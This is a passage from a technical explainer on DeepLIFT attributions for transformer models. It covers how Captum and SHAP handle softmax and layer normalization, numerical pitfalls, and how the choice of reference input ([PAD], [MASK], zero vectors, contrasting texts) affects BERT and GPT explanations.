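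The preprint also has a formula that gives every input of a function the same multiplier, $\Delta y / \sum_i \Delta x_i$. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest it for functions with one input, where it is the same as the Rescale rule. It would fail on a softmax because the denominator can be zero even when the outputs change. For example, if one of two scores rises from 0 to 1 and the other falls from 0 to −1, the denominator is zero, but the weights change from 0.5 each to 0.881 and 0.119.

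### Four ways to divide the same change

Suppose a query attends to two tokens, A and B. On the reference input, both scores are 0, so each token has a weight of 0.5. On the actual text, A's score is 2 and B's is 0.1, which raises A's weight to $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{0.1}) = 0.870$. The table shows four ways to divide this rise of 0.370 between the two scores. The figures are illustrative and do not come from a published experiment.

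| Treatment of the softmax | Credit to A's score | Credit to B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | +0.388 | −0.018 |
| Exponential, sum and division | +0.396 | −0.026 |
| Rescale, entry by entry | +0.370 | 0 |
| Subtract the maximum, then rescale each score | 0 | +0.370 |

All four rows add up to 0.370, so all four treatments satisfy summation-to-delta. But B's score rose, which can only lower A's weight, so B's credit should be slightly negative, as it is in the top two rows. The bottom row gives B's score all the credit for the increase in A's weight, even though the rise in B's score made that increase smaller.

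**Shapley values.** Raising A's score while B's is still 0 raises A's weight from 0.500 to 0.881, a gain of 0.381. If B's score has already risen, A's weight goes from 0.475 to 0.870, a gain of 0.395, so the average gain is 0.388. Raising B's score changes A's weight by −0.025 if it happens first and by −0.011 if it happens last, for an average of −0.018.

DeepLIFT can handle a softmax as a series of smaller operations. The Rescale rule covers the exponentials, and the Linear rule covers their sum. Dividing by the sum means multiplying by its reciprocal, so the Rescale rule covers the reciprocal and the symmetric product rule covers the multiplication.

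| Quantity | On the reference | On the input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of A's score | 1 | 7.389 | 6.389 |
| Exponential of B's score | 1 | 1.105 | 0.105 |
| Sum of the exponentials | 2 | 8.494 | 6.494 |
| Reciprocal of the sum | 0.5 | 0.1177 | −0.3823 |
| A's weight | 0.5 | 0.870 | 0.370 |

In the division, the numerator gets its difference times the average reciprocal of the sum, $6.389 \times 0.3089 = 1.973$. The sum gets the remaining −1.603, which splits between the two exponentials in proportion to their differences, with −1.577 going to A and −0.026 to B. A's score gets a total of $1.973 - 1.577 = 0.396$.

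For any number of tokens, let $E_j = e^{s_j}$, let $S$ be the sum of the exponentials, let $\bar E_j$ be the average of $E_j$ over the two runs, and let $m_{a_j}$ be the multiplier arriving at weight $a_j$. The multiplier for a score is then

$$m_{s_j} = \frac{\Delta E_j}{\Delta s_j}\left[\frac12\left(\frac1S + \frac1{S^0}\right) m_{a_j} - \frac{1}{S\,S^0}\sum_l \bar E_l\, m_{a_l}\right].$$

Adding the same constant to every $m_{a_j}$ leaves this unchanged, because the average exponentials sum to $\tfrac12(S+S^0)$ and the two terms cancel. Adding a constant to all the values changes how the symmetric product rule credits the individual weights, but this cancellation removes the difference when the credit is propagated to the scores.

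**Applying Rescale entry by entry** is a shortcut that treats each weight as a function of its own score alone, so A's score gets credit for the whole change in A's weight. Captum does this when a model calls softmax through PyTorch's `nn.Softmax` module.

The shortcut's error is more serious for the attention output, which uses both weights, than for A's weight alone. If the values are 4 for A and 1 for B in both runs, the output rises by $3 \times 0.370 = 1.110$. Working entry by entry, the shortcut gives A's score $4 \times 0.370 = 1.480$ and B's score −0.370, while the Shapley values are 1.164 and −0.054. The shortcut therefore makes B look almost seven times as influential as it is. Subtracting 1 from both values would change the shortcut's credit for B to zero, even though the model would use B in the same way.

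### Subtracting the maximum

Blanchard, Higham and Higham explain in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* that software rarely computes a softmax by the textbook formula because the exponentials can overflow, exceeding the largest number the computer can store. In 32-bit arithmetic this happens at about $e^{89}$. A common remedy is to subtract a query's largest score from all its scores before exponentiating, which leaves the weights mathematically unchanged.

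When a model calls softmax as a function instead of a module, the June 2026 version of Captum's source first subtracts the maximum score. It then applies the exponential, sum and division rules to the shifted scores and rescales the result to the original scores, but this rescaling assigns credit incorrectly.

In the example, the maximum is 0 on the reference and 2 on the actual text, so A's shifted score is 0 in both runs, while B's falls from 0 to −1.9. The softmax rules correctly assign the full 0.370 to B's shifted score. To convert back to the original scores, Captum multiplies each multiplier by the change in the shifted score divided by the change in the original score. This factor is $0/2 = 0$ for A and $-1.9/0.1 = -19$ for B, so B's original score also receives the full 0.370.

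But B's shifted score fell because A's score rose and was the maximum used for the shift. Captum's rescaling can't account for this because it treats each shifted score as a function of its own original score. It gives B's score a multiplier of +3.70, but the actual slope of A's weight with respect to B's score stays between −0.25 and −0.11 from the reference to the input.

SHAP's *deep_tf.py*, the TensorFlow code behind another widely used implementation of DeepLIFT, handles softmax in the same way. It subtracts the maximum, even though a comment above the code says it doesn't because this "might mess up the attributions".

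One repair is to treat the maximum as a separate input. Subtraction is linear, so the original scores have the same multipliers as the shifted scores, and the maximum's multiplier is minus their sum. In the example, the shifted scores have multipliers of 0.250 for A and −0.195 for B, so the maximum's multiplier is −0.055. A's score supplied the maximum, so this amount is added to A's multiplier. A's credit is then $2 \times (0.250 - 0.055) = 0.389$ and B's is $0.1 \times (-0.195) = -0.019$. These credits are very close to the Shapley values and identical to those from integrated gradients. Neither Captum's softmax function nor SHAP's includes this step. The repair would also need a rule for cases where different tokens supply the maximum in the two runs.

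### Why checking the sum misses the error

The usual test of a DeepLIFT implementation is the convergence delta, the gap between the summed contributions and the true output difference. All four treatments in the example pass this test. Lightrun's *Large DeepLift delta with BERT explicit softmax init* reproduces a 2020 bug report in which the test guided the choice of rule. A user changed a BERT model so that Captum would recognize its softmax, and the convergence delta went from −1.9 to about −12.4 million. The user found the attributions misleading both before and after the change, especially compared with integrated gradients.

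A Captum maintainer reproduced the problem with a small model that ends in a softmax over three scores. The scores go from (0, 0, 0) to (3, 3, 0), and the output is the first token's weight. The maintainer reported that the contributions added up only with the plain Rescale rule, which Captum now applies to the module.

The sum is correct. The token's weight rises by 0.155, from 0.333 to 0.488, and Rescale attributes all of this to the token's own score. But the Shapley values are +0.509 for its own score and −0.355 for the other score that rose to 3. The two scores have large, opposite effects, and the entry-by-entry rule shows only the small net effect.

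Kakati and Puhan also check that a DeepLIFT multiplier approaches the ordinary derivative as the actual input approaches the reference. This check would have caught the problem. When they deliberately put a wrong derivative for the SiLU activation function into their code, the sums stayed correct, but the derivative check detected the error.

The same check shows which softmax rules are correct for small changes. When both scores are 0, the derivative of A's weight is 0.25 with respect to A's score and −0.25 with respect to B's. If the scores move away from 0 by tiny amounts in the example's 20-to-1 ratio, treating softmax as an exponential, a sum and a division gives multipliers that approach 0.25 and −0.25. The entry-by-entry multipliers approach 0.2375 and 0, and those of Captum's softmax function approach 0 and 4.75. Both shortcuts are therefore wrong even for very small changes, where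 the joint term is negligible.

### Scores that hardly change

The entry-by-entry rule can also break summation-to-delta. Let A's score rise from 0 to 2 as before, but let B's stay at exactly 0. B's weight still falls, from 0.500 to 0.119, because A's exponential has grown. The rule attributes this fall of 0.381 to B's score, but to do so it would have to divide by the change in that score, which is zero. When a score changes by less than $10^{-10}$, Captum uses the ordinary derivative instead and later multiplies it by the change in score. Here that product is zero, so the attributions omit the −0.381.

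With values of 4 and 1, the attention output rises by 1.142, but the contributions sum to 1.523. Captum's softmax function does worse here. It assigns zero to A because A's shifted score doesn't change, and zero to B because B's original score doesn't change, so none of the rise is attributed to either.

If the reference for BERT keeps the special tokens [CLS] and [SEP] in place, their vectors entering the first block are exactly the same in the input and reference runs, and so are the attention scores between them. The corresponding attention weights still change, because softmax computes each weight from all the scores, and the other tokens' scores change.

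A score that changes very little causes a different problem. Suppose B's score rises by 0.001. The entry-by-entry rule gives it a multiplier of about −381 for B's weight, because $-381 \times 0.001$ equals the required contribution of −0.381. That contribution is an ordinary size, but DeepLIFT also passes the multiplier back to the query and the key. If the query raised the score by 0.5 and the key lowered it by 0.499, their contributions are about −190 and +190. These almost cancel in the total, but they can dominate the attributions of the tokens they came from.

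### Large scores, and scores that share a constant

Decomposing softmax into an exponential, a sum and a division worked well in the example because the scores were small. If the scores instead rise from (0, 0) to (10, 5), A's weight goes from 0.5 to 0.993. The Shapley values for the two scores are then +0.743 and −0.250, but the decomposition gives +37.1 and −36.6.

The exponential of A's score now grows from 1 to about 22,026. In the division, the numerator receives a contribution of about +5,506.9 and the sum about −5,506.4. B's exponential accounts for only 0.66% of the growth in the sum, but its share of the sum's contribution is still about −36.6. The contributions satisfy summation-to-delta throughout.

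Subtracting each run's own maximum from its scores helps, because no exponential can then exceed 1. With the maximum's credit passed back to A, the contributions are +0.987 and −0.493. Software already makes this shift for numerical reasons, and it is also useful for attribution if the rule accounts for where the maximum came from. Subtracting the same constant in both runs wouldn't help, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor.

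The Shapley values are a useful standard for comparison here, but they are also partly arbitrary. A softmax depends only on the differences between a query's scores, while the Shapley values also depend on the scores' absolute levels. In the original example, adding 1 to both actual scores leaves the weights at 0.870 and 0.130 but changes the Shapley values from +0.388 and −0.018 to +0.536 and −0.166.

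Such a shared constant arises in BERT, where the linear map that produces the keys has a bias $b_K$ that adds $q_i \cdot b_K/\sqrt d$ to every score of query $i$. This term cancels in the softmax, but it differs between the reference and the actual text because the query differs. A rule gives it no net credit if the multipliers for one query's scores sum to zero, as the derivatives of a softmax do. In the example, the repaired version of the maximum rule meets this condition, with multipliers of +0.195 and −0.195. Splitting the softmax into exponential, sum and division does not, with multipliers of +0.198 and −0.260. The same concern led Shrikumar and colleagues to subtract a mean at the output layer.

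### Layer normalization

Kakati and Puhan give a reference-based rule for layer normalization. They developed it for the image classifier VMamba, but BERT and GPT-2 use the same operation, so the same algebra applies. Like the decomposition of the softmax, the rule breaks the operation into steps that existing rules can handle.

Let $x$ be a vector with $D$ coordinates and mean $\mu$. Layer normalization computes

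$$c = x - \mu, \qquad v = \frac1D \sum_i c_i^2, \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma_i\, r\, c_i + \beta_i ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A bar again means the average of the actual and reference values. Starting from the multipliers $m_{y_i}$ at the output, the backward pass goes as follows.

1. **Scale and bias.** $\gamma$ is fixed and $\beta$ cancels, so by the Linear rule the product $r c_i$ gets the multiplier $g_i = \gamma_i m_{y_i}$.
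2. **Product.** Both $r$ and $c_i$ change, so the symmetric product rule applies. Each $c_i$ gets $\bar r\, g_i$. All the coordinates share $r$, which therefore collects a multiplier from each of them, $m_r = \sum_i g_i\, \bar c_i$.
3. **Inverse root.** $r$ depends only on $v$, so Rescale gives $m_v = m_r\, \Delta r/\Delta v$.
4. **Variance.** Since $\Delta(c_i^2) = 2\bar c_i\, \Delta c_i$, each $c_i$ gets a further $\tfrac2D \bar c_i\, m_v$. Adding the two routes gives $m_{c_i} = \bar r\, g_i + \tfrac2D \bar c_i\, m_v$.
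5. **Centring.** Each coordinate also affects the mean, and the Linear rule gives $m_{x_i} = m_{c_i} - \tfrac1D\sum_l m_{c_l}$.

Summation-to-delta holds for the whole rule because it holds at each step. The rule also passes the derivative check, since the averages and the ratio $\Delta r/\Delta v$ approach the values in the ordinary gradient as the two runs converge. The centring step subtracts the mean from the multipliers, so adding the same amount to every coordinate, which doesn't change the output, gets no credit.

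For example, suppose the vector changes from (1, −1, 1, −1) to (7, −1, 1, 1), with $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and a negligible $\epsilon$. The mean rises from 0 to 2, the variance rises from 1 to 9, and $r$ falls from 1 to 1/3. The first coordinate of the output rises from 1 to 5/3, so the difference to divide is 2/3.

The first centred coordinate rises from 1 to 5. At the average $r$ of 2/3, this contributes $4 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac83$. The fall in $r$ contributes $-\tfrac23 \times 3 = -2$, and the variance step passes this contribution back to the centred coordinates. After the centring step, the multipliers for the four original coordinates are 1/8, 1/12, −1/6 and −1/24. The first coordinate rises by 6 and contributes +0.750, and the fourth rises by 2 and contributes −0.083. The other two do not change, so they contribute zero.

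The contributions sum to the correct total, but as with the attention layer, they differ from the Shapley values of the whole operation, which are +0.883 and −0.217. The signs do agree here, and the first coordinate's contribution is within about 15% of its Shapley value.

Whether the division of credit among coordinates affects a token's score depends on which normalization layer it happens in. Layer normalization treats each position separately, and a token's score is the sum over its coordinates. In BERT's first normalization, which acts on the embeddings, a rule could therefore divide credit among a token's coordinates in any way that preserves the total without changing the token's score.

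In higher layers, the vector entering the normalization is the sum of a residual path and an attention output, which carry information from different tokens. Suppose the change in the example's first coordinate came from the residual path and the change in the fourth came from attention. The residual path would get +0.750 and attention −0.083, so an error in dividing credit among coordinates would also be an error in dividing it among tokens. Methods that treat the standard deviation as a constant avoid steps 3 and 4, but they ignore how the input changes the scale.

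### GELU, gated activations and residual connections

The Rescale rule already covers the GELU. If its input goes from −1 to 2, its output goes from −0.159 to 1.954, and the multiplier is $2.113/3 = 0.704$. The slope at 2 is 1.085, so multiplying the slope by the input difference would overstate the contribution by about half. The multiplier can also be negative, because the GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. When the input rises from −3 to −0.75, for instance, the output falls from −0.004 to −0.170.

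Many newer language models, unlike the original BERT and GPT-2, use a gated activation in the feed-forward layer. The layer computes two linear maps of the same vector, applies a nonlinearity such as the SiLU, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, to one of them, and multiplies the result by the other. DeepLIFT needs the Rescale rule for the nonlinearity and the symmetric product rule for the multiplication. If the input to the SiLU goes from 0 to 2 and the other factor from 1 to 3, the SiLU's output rises from 0 to 1.762 and the product from 0 to 5.285. The gate's contribution is $1.762 \times 2 = 3.523$ and the other factor's is $2 \times 0.881 = 1.762$.

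In a residual connection $y = x + F(x)$, where $F$ is an attention or feed-forward layer, $x$ receives the multiplier $m_y$ directly, plus the multiplier propagated back through $F$. Kakati and Puhan found that the direct paths in VMamba carried between 38% and 84% of the credit in each block.

The position of the normalization affects how exact this direct path is. In GPT-2, a multiplier passes through a single final normalization and can then follow the residual path from the last block to the embeddings unchanged. BERT-base normalizes after each addition, so even its most direct path crosses 24 layer normalizations in the blocks and one more at the embeddings, each of which needs the five-step rule or a substitute.

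## Choosing a reference input for text

DeepLIFT takes the difference between a model's output on the actual input and its output on a reference input, and divides it among the input features. The choice of reference therefore determines the size of the difference to be divided. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They used a black background for digits and typical letter frequencies for DNA, but left open how to compute a good reference from data.

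Text has no equivalent of a black image. In a picture of a digit, black pixels mark empty space, and they appear in every training image. Each position in a sentence has to hold some vector, and it is hard to find one that carries no meaning but that the model was trained to process. Padding and zero vectors carry little meaning, but the model has had little or no training on them, and the ordinary words it was trained on carry meaning.

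The table lists the main candidates for explaining the review "the film was good".

| Reference | What fills the four positions | The contributions explain the change from |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embeddings | Vectors of zeros | No word vectors at all |
| [PAD] | The token that fills short texts up to a fixed length | Filler |
| [MASK] | The token that hides words in BERT's training | Four hidden words |
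| [UNK] | The token for anything outside the vocabulary | Four unrecognized words |
| Mean embedding | The average of all token embeddings | An average word in each position |
| Shuffled tokens | "was good film the" | The same words in another order |
| Random tokens | "seven harbour of but" | Unrelated words |
| Many references | A hundred other texts, one at a time | Typical text |
| Contrasting text | "the film was bad" | One specific alternative |

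### What stays the same in both runs

For any of these references, the user must also decide how to handle the position vectors, special tokens and attention mask.

If both runs use the same position vectors, a token's score reflects the token and not its place in the text. *BiPETE* (2025), which uses a transformer to predict substance use disorders from health records, applies the same idea to time. Its reference replaces every medical code with padding but keeps the original embeddings for the visit and how many days ago it took place.

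[CLS] and [SEP] usually stay in place too. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a worked example with DistilBERT, builds the reference by replacing ordinary tokens with [PAD] but keeping [CLS], [SEP] and [UNK]. Those three get a score of exactly zero because their embeddings are the same in the input and the reference. [CLS] can still be important despite its zero score. Its vector changes in every later layer as it gathers information from the words, and the credit for those changes goes to the words. Replacing [CLS] would give some of the credit to a token that is the same in every text. It would also make the classification head use the output from a position that always held [CLS] during training.

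When a reference replaces words with [PAD] tokens, both runs need the attention mask of the actual text. The mask marks positions that the model should ignore, which normally include all [PAD] tokens. If the software builds a new mask for the reference, the model ignores the replaced positions in the reference run, and [CLS] can attend only to itself and [SEP]. Part of the output difference then comes from the change of mask, which can't be attributed to any token's embedding. The attention scores for the replaced positions also go from minus infinity in the reference run to a finite number in the actual run, so their differences from reference are infinite and DeepLIFT can't compute multipliers for them.

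### Zero vectors and special tokens

**Zero embeddings** are easy to implement. Nayak and Timmapathini (2021), in *Using Integrated Gradients and Constituency Parse Trees to explain Linguistic Acceptability*, used a vector of 768 zeros for a BERT model that judges whether sentences are grammatical. One argument for zeros, which Bartička (2023), in *Attribution Methods for Explaining Transformers*, attributes to Sundararajan and colleagues, is that unimportant words tend to have embeddings with a small norm. A zero vector would then be an extreme case of an unimportant word. But no token in the vocabulary has this embedding, so the model never saw it in training. Zeroing only the token embedding keeps the position vector, but zeroing the sum of the two also removes the position and causes numerical problems in layer normalization.

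The usual choice is [PAD], according to *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021). Researchers disagree about whether models treat it as empty. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) argues that models learn to treat [PAD] as uninformative because it appears in training regardless of a text's content. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) argues that the [PAD] embedding is untrained, so it could happen to lie close to a word with a specific meaning. Enguehard's argument is stronger for models trained with an attention mask, which stops other positions from reading [PAD], so the model cannot learn that it is uninformative. If the DeepLIFT reference is then run with the actual text's mask, the model attends to [PAD] for the first time.

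**[MASK]** is a more familiar input for BERT, which was trained to predict the words it hides. Enguehard suggests that this training should make the [MASK] embedding about equally close to every word. But only 15% of the tokens were hidden during training, and an all-[MASK] reference hides every token. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) gives some evidence that BERT can handle such high masking rates. It used BERT to score rearrangements of 1,000 texts, starting from a fully masked text and revealing one token at a time. For every text, at least some rearrangements received different scores, so the predictions had not collapsed completely. The paper does not claim that they were accurate. Fine-tuning also normally uses no [MASK] tokens, so a sentiment classifier may not have been trained on them since pretraining.

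A [MASK] reference also has a meaning of its own, because [MASK] represents a hidden word that BERT may predict from the surrounding text. If the reference kept "the film was" and masked only "good", BERT could still predict an adjective of praise. If every word were masked, BERT could use only the positions and the length of the text.

**[UNK]** stands for a piece of text that the tokenizer can't represent. BERT's tokenizer breaks most unfamiliar words into known pieces, so [UNK] is rare in ordinary English, but it is common in some datasets. Seldon's example uses film reviews stored with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and several of the reviews contain [UNK] in place of a name or rare word. A classifier fine-tuned on these reviews would have been trained on many examples of [UNK], but it might have learned to associate the token with actors' names rather than with missing information.

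**The mean embedding** is the closest equivalent of the DNA reference with expected letter frequencies. If each letter is a vector with a single 1, the average of those vectors contains the frequencies. For text, the same calculation averages tens of thousands of token embeddings, weighted by frequency if the user wants a typical word rather than a typical vocabulary entry. Even if the average is neutral in every coordinate, it may not be a neutral input, because the network applies nonlinear functions to combinations of coordinates and was not trained on this vector.

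### Shuffled text, random text and many references

Shuffling works well for DNA because the signals in the 2017 experiments were short sequences of letters in a particular order. Shuffling destroyed those sequences but preserved the letter frequencies. In a film review, much of the signal is in individual words, which survive shuffling. A classifier will probably still classify "was good film the" as positive, so the output difference will be small and the scores must sum to nearly zero. Shuffled references are more useful for questions about word order, such as why a model rates "good, not bad" higher than "bad, not good".

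Random tokens remove the original words, but a single random text may have a sentiment of its own. Averaging over many of them helps. If DeepLIFT computes contributions $C_i^{(r)}$ for references $r = 1, \dots, R$, the averages satisfy

$$\sum_i \frac1R \sum_{r=1}^{R} C_i^{(r)} = t - \frac1R \sum_{r=1}^{R} t^{(r)},$$

where $t^{(r)}$ is the output on reference $r$. The contributions thus explain how the output differs from the average output on the references. Each reference needs its own forward and backward pass, because the multipliers depend on it. If a token's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 across random references, averaging 100 of them leaves a standard error of 0.05.

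Using the mean embedding of many real texts as the reference is not equivalent to using each text as a reference and averaging the contributions. For example, if a ReLU has an input of 1, references of −1 and 1 give contributions of 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. The mean of the two references is 0, which gives a contribution of 1.

DeepSHAP, the version of DeepLIFT in the SHAP library, averages over a set of background inputs in this way to approximate Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee justify combining DeepLIFT with Shapley values by assuming that the input features are independent and that the network is linear. Neither assumption holds for a transformer applied to text. Shapley values also depend on texts that mix words from the background and the actual text. With "my order arrived late" as the background for "the film was good", one of the mixtures is "the order was late". If words were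 independent, such a mixture would be as likely as any other text, but in real language it may be ungrammatical or have a meaning that neither text has.

DeepSHAP never runs the network on inputs that mix tokens from the input text and a background text, because DeepLIFT uses only the two complete texts. DeepLIFT's rules for products and nonlinearities only approximate the effect of these mixtures. Using more background texts reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct this approximation.

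Background texts also need the same number of tokens as the text to be explained. Padding shorter ones would bring back the problem with the attention mask. A user could instead cut passages of the right length from a collection of ordinary text. Most of their content would resemble the model's training data, though sentences cut off partway might not.

### Contrasting texts

A user who chooses a contrasting text as the reference does not have to find a neutral input. To learn why a model prefers "the acting was wonderful" to "the lighting was dreadful", the user can make one the input and the other the reference. Both are ordinary sentences with the same positions, special tokens and mask. The words "the" and "was" get zero attribution, and DeepLIFT divides the difference in the model's output across the other two positions.

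With the Rescale and symmetric product rules, swapping the input and reference texts reverses the sign of every contribution, because each input's difference from reference changes sign while the average slopes and average factors stay the same. This is also true with a [PAD] reference, but an explanation of why padding scored lower than a review is rarely useful.

The tokens of the input and the reference have to line up. If "wonderful" is one token and its replacement in the reference is three, every later token is compared with the wrong one. The choice of reference also limits which words can receive a nonzero attribution. If the input and reference reviews both begin with "Sadly", that word gets an attribution of zero even if it has a large effect on both outputs.

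When the input and reference differ in only one token, DeepLIFT gives no new information about the tokens. Summation-to-delta assigns the whole output difference to the changed token, and you could get the same number by running two forward passes and subtracting the outputs. The backward pass is still useful for finding which attention heads and layers contributed to the difference, as attribution patching does.

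### References for GPT

GPT-2 has no [MASK] token. Enguehard recommends [PAD] for such models, but the published GPT-2 vocabulary lacks that token too. Users often substitute the end-of-text token, which separates documents in the training data. GPT-2 predicts the start of a new document after this token, so the contributions measure how the prompt changes a word's score compared with its score at the start of a document. A long input made of copies of this token is also unlike normal training text.

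*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses [MASK] as the reference because its model learned to fill in [MASK] tokens. The paper argues that models that generate text from left to right have no trained equivalent, because they never learned to treat zero embeddings or padding as an absence of information. Real passages and contrasting prompts avoid this problem for GPT, which was trained on ordinary text.

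The reference prefix must have as many tokens as the actual one, because deleting a token would shift every later token and leave one without a counterpart. When GPT generates an answer, the prefix includes the words it has already produced. If the reference replaces the whole prefix, the earlier part of the answer can receive credit for the next word. If it replaces only the prompt, all the credit goes to the prompt, and the explanation covers what the prompt adds given the earlier part of the answer.

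Causal attention makes it simpler to use a contrasting prompt as the reference. Suppose two prompts share their first ten tokens. GPT's vectors at those positions depend only on the tokens up to that point, so they are identical in both runs at every layer. Their differences from reference are zero, and none of the output difference comes from changes at those positions. In BERT, changing the eleventh token alters the vectors at all positions, including the ten shared ones, from the first attention layer onward.

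The shared tokens can still affect the result because later positions use their keys and values, which influence the multipliers of the tokens that changed. For example, a "not" in the shared opening may reverse the sign of the credit for a later "good" while getting a score of zero itself.

### When all reference values are equal

Some references put the same vector in every position. This affects how much credit DeepLIFT can give to the attention weights, and through them to the queries and keys. For one query, the change in the attention output is

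$$\Delta o_i = \sum_j a^0_{ij}\,\Delta v_j + \sum_j v^0_j\,\Delta a_{ij} + \sum_j \Delta a_{ij}\,\Delta v_j .$$

The second sum is the first-order credit for the weights, meaning the effect of changing the weights while the values stay at their references. If every reference value equals the same vector $v^0$, this sum becomes $v^0 \sum_j \Delta a_{ij}$. The weights sum to one in both runs, so their changes sum to zero, and shifting attention among identical values gets zero total credit.

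All the credit for the weights then comes from the joint term. If the reference queries and keys are also the same in every position, the reference weights are all $1/n$ for $n$ tokens, and the change can be written as

$$\Delta o_i = \Big(\frac1n\sum_j v_j - v^0\Big) + \Big(\sum_j a_{ij} v_j - \frac1n\sum_j v_j\Big).$$

The first bracket is what would happen if the model attended equally to every word of the actual text. The second, the joint term, is the effect of attending to some words more than others. The symmetric product rule assigns only half of this term to the attention weights.

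The earlier example, in which the values went from (1, 1) to (4, 1) and the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), had this property. The plain average of the actual values is 2.5 and the reference output is 1, so the first bracket is 1.5. Attention raises the output from 2.5 to 3.7, so the second bracket is 1.2, and the weights are credited with half of that, 0.6.

A different reference would divide the credit differently. Suppose the reference text already had values of 4 and 1 but attended equally to both tokens. The output would still rise by 1.2, from 2.5 to 3.7, when the weights changed, but the weights would get all the credit because the values would stay the same. A contrasting text can therefore give full credit to a change in attention, whereas a uniform reference always gives half of the effect to the values.

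The cancellation is exact in every layer if the vectors entering the first block, including their position information, are identical at all positions. Every position then has the same query, key and value, so attention returns the same vector everywhere and the next layer also starts with identical vectors. References made of [PAD] or [MASK] tokens don't quite meet this condition because they normally keep the position vectors, [CLS] and [SEP]. With these references, the first-order credit depends on how the reference values vary by position and between special and ordinary tokens.

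*LIG* (2026), which applies integrated gradients within single transformer layers, uses a reference in which every token has the same vector, that of the token whose attention it is explaining. That token's vector is therefore the same in the input and the reference, so its contribution to itself is always zero. *LIG* instead takes the token's score from a run with a zero reference and rescales it to match the scores of the other tokens.

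The terms cancel only when summed over all weights. Each weight still receives $v^0\Delta a_{ij}$, and the entry-by-entry softmax shortcut passes this arbitrary amount on to the attention scores.

### A zero vector entering layer normalization

If the reference sets the sum of the token, position and any segment embeddings to zero, the first layer normalization receives a vector with zero variance. Its inverse root, $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$, is then $r^0 = 1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Hugging Face's configurations set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-12}$ for BERT and $10^{-5}$ for GPT-2, so $r^0$ is 1,000,000 in BERT and about 316 in GPT-2. For a vector with a variance of 1, the inverse root is close to 1. Zeroing only the token embeddings avoids the zero variance, because the position vectors still vary across coordinates.

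The five-step rule for layer normalization uses the average of $r$ and $r^0$, which is about 500,000 in BERT. Suppose the actual vector is (1, −1, 1, −1), with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The first output coordinate rises from 0 to 1. At the product step, the centred coordinate contributes +500,000.5 and the inverse root contributes −499,999.5. After the remaining steps, the four original coordinates have the following contributions.

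| Coordinate | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | +250,000.5 | +79.6 |
| Second | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Third | −250,000.0 | −79.1 |
| Fourth | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

These huge numbers all belong to the same token, so in exact arithmetic they would cancel and the token's score would be correct. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, numbers just under 500,000 are 1/32 apart, so each one can be off by more than 0.015. BERT-base has 768 coordinates per token, and their combined rounding errors could easily exceed a typical token's score. In 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest number is 65,504, the calculation would overflow.

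Integrated gradients has a related problem when the reference is a fully zeroed input. Along the straight line from zero to the actual vector, BERT's first normalization reaches 71% of its final output after one millionth of the path and 99.5% after one hundred-thousandth, so fifty evenly spaced gradients would miss almost the entire change. Poor results from integrated gradients with this reference may therefore reflect the numerical approximation more than the reference itself. DeepLIFT avoids this error because it compares the endpoints directly.

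### How much the reference matters in experiments

Most tests of references on BERT-type models use integrated gradients. Given the same reference, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT divide the same output difference among the input words, so measurements of the model's output on the reference apply to both. Results about which words score highest apply to DeepLIFT only if the two methods rank words similarly, and Ancona and colleagues found the closest agreement on simple models. Results about the path between the reference and the text don't apply to DeepLIFT, because it never runs the model on intermediate points.

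*Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) tested how well different references remove the signal from a model that judges whether a document is relevant to a search query. It measured the gap between the outputs for "relevant" and "not relevant", averaged over 1,000 examples. A gap near zero means the signal is gone. Replacing all tokens with [PAD] gave a gap of 0.21, and replacing them with zero vectors gave 0.67. Replacing only the query with either [PAD] or zero vectors gave 1. Any signal that remains in the reference run is missing from the output difference, so neither DeepLIFT nor integrated gradients can explain it.

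Sanyal and Ren were concerned that points halfway between a word and [PAD] may be far from any real word, so the gradients there may be unreliable. Their method, discretized integrated gradients, instead follows a path that passes close to real words. With a [PAD] reference, it beat standard integrated gradients in most of their tests. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) also proposes a path that stays near real words.

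Enguehard's results suggest that the reference may matter more than the path. He repeated the comparison on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) with three datasets of film reviews. One measure was comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the top-scoring 20% of words. With [MASK] as the reference, standard integrated gradients scored higher than the discretized version in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

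Enguehard also tested DeepLIFT itself, so this is the most direct evidence on the question. The table shows DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness scores with [PAD] and then [MASK] as the reference. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.061 → 0.090 | 0.053 → 0.170 | 0.078 → 0.093 |
| IMDB | 0.027 → 0.070 | −0.005 → 0.117 | 0.031 → 0.056 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.076 → 0.123 | 0.017 → 0.101 | 0.056 → 0.080 |

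[MASK] did better as the reference input in all nine cases, and the average rose from 0.044 to 0.100. For DistilBERT on IMDB, removing the words that DeepLIFT ranked highest with [PAD] as the reference made the model slightly more confident. [MASK] also did better in all nine cases on sufficiency, which measures how much the model's probability falls when only the top 20% of words remain.

Gradient times input provides a check, since it doesn't use [PAD] or [MASK] as a reference. Its comprehensiveness differed by less than 0.01 between the two sets of results, so most of DeepLIFT's gains are too large to be noise. The gain of 0.015 for RoBERTa on SST-2 is less certain. A third measure, log-odds, changed substantially even for gradient times input (from −0.454 to −0.263 for BERT on SST-2, for example). Something besides the reference must have changed in the log-odds test, so its results can't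 be used to compare the two tokens.

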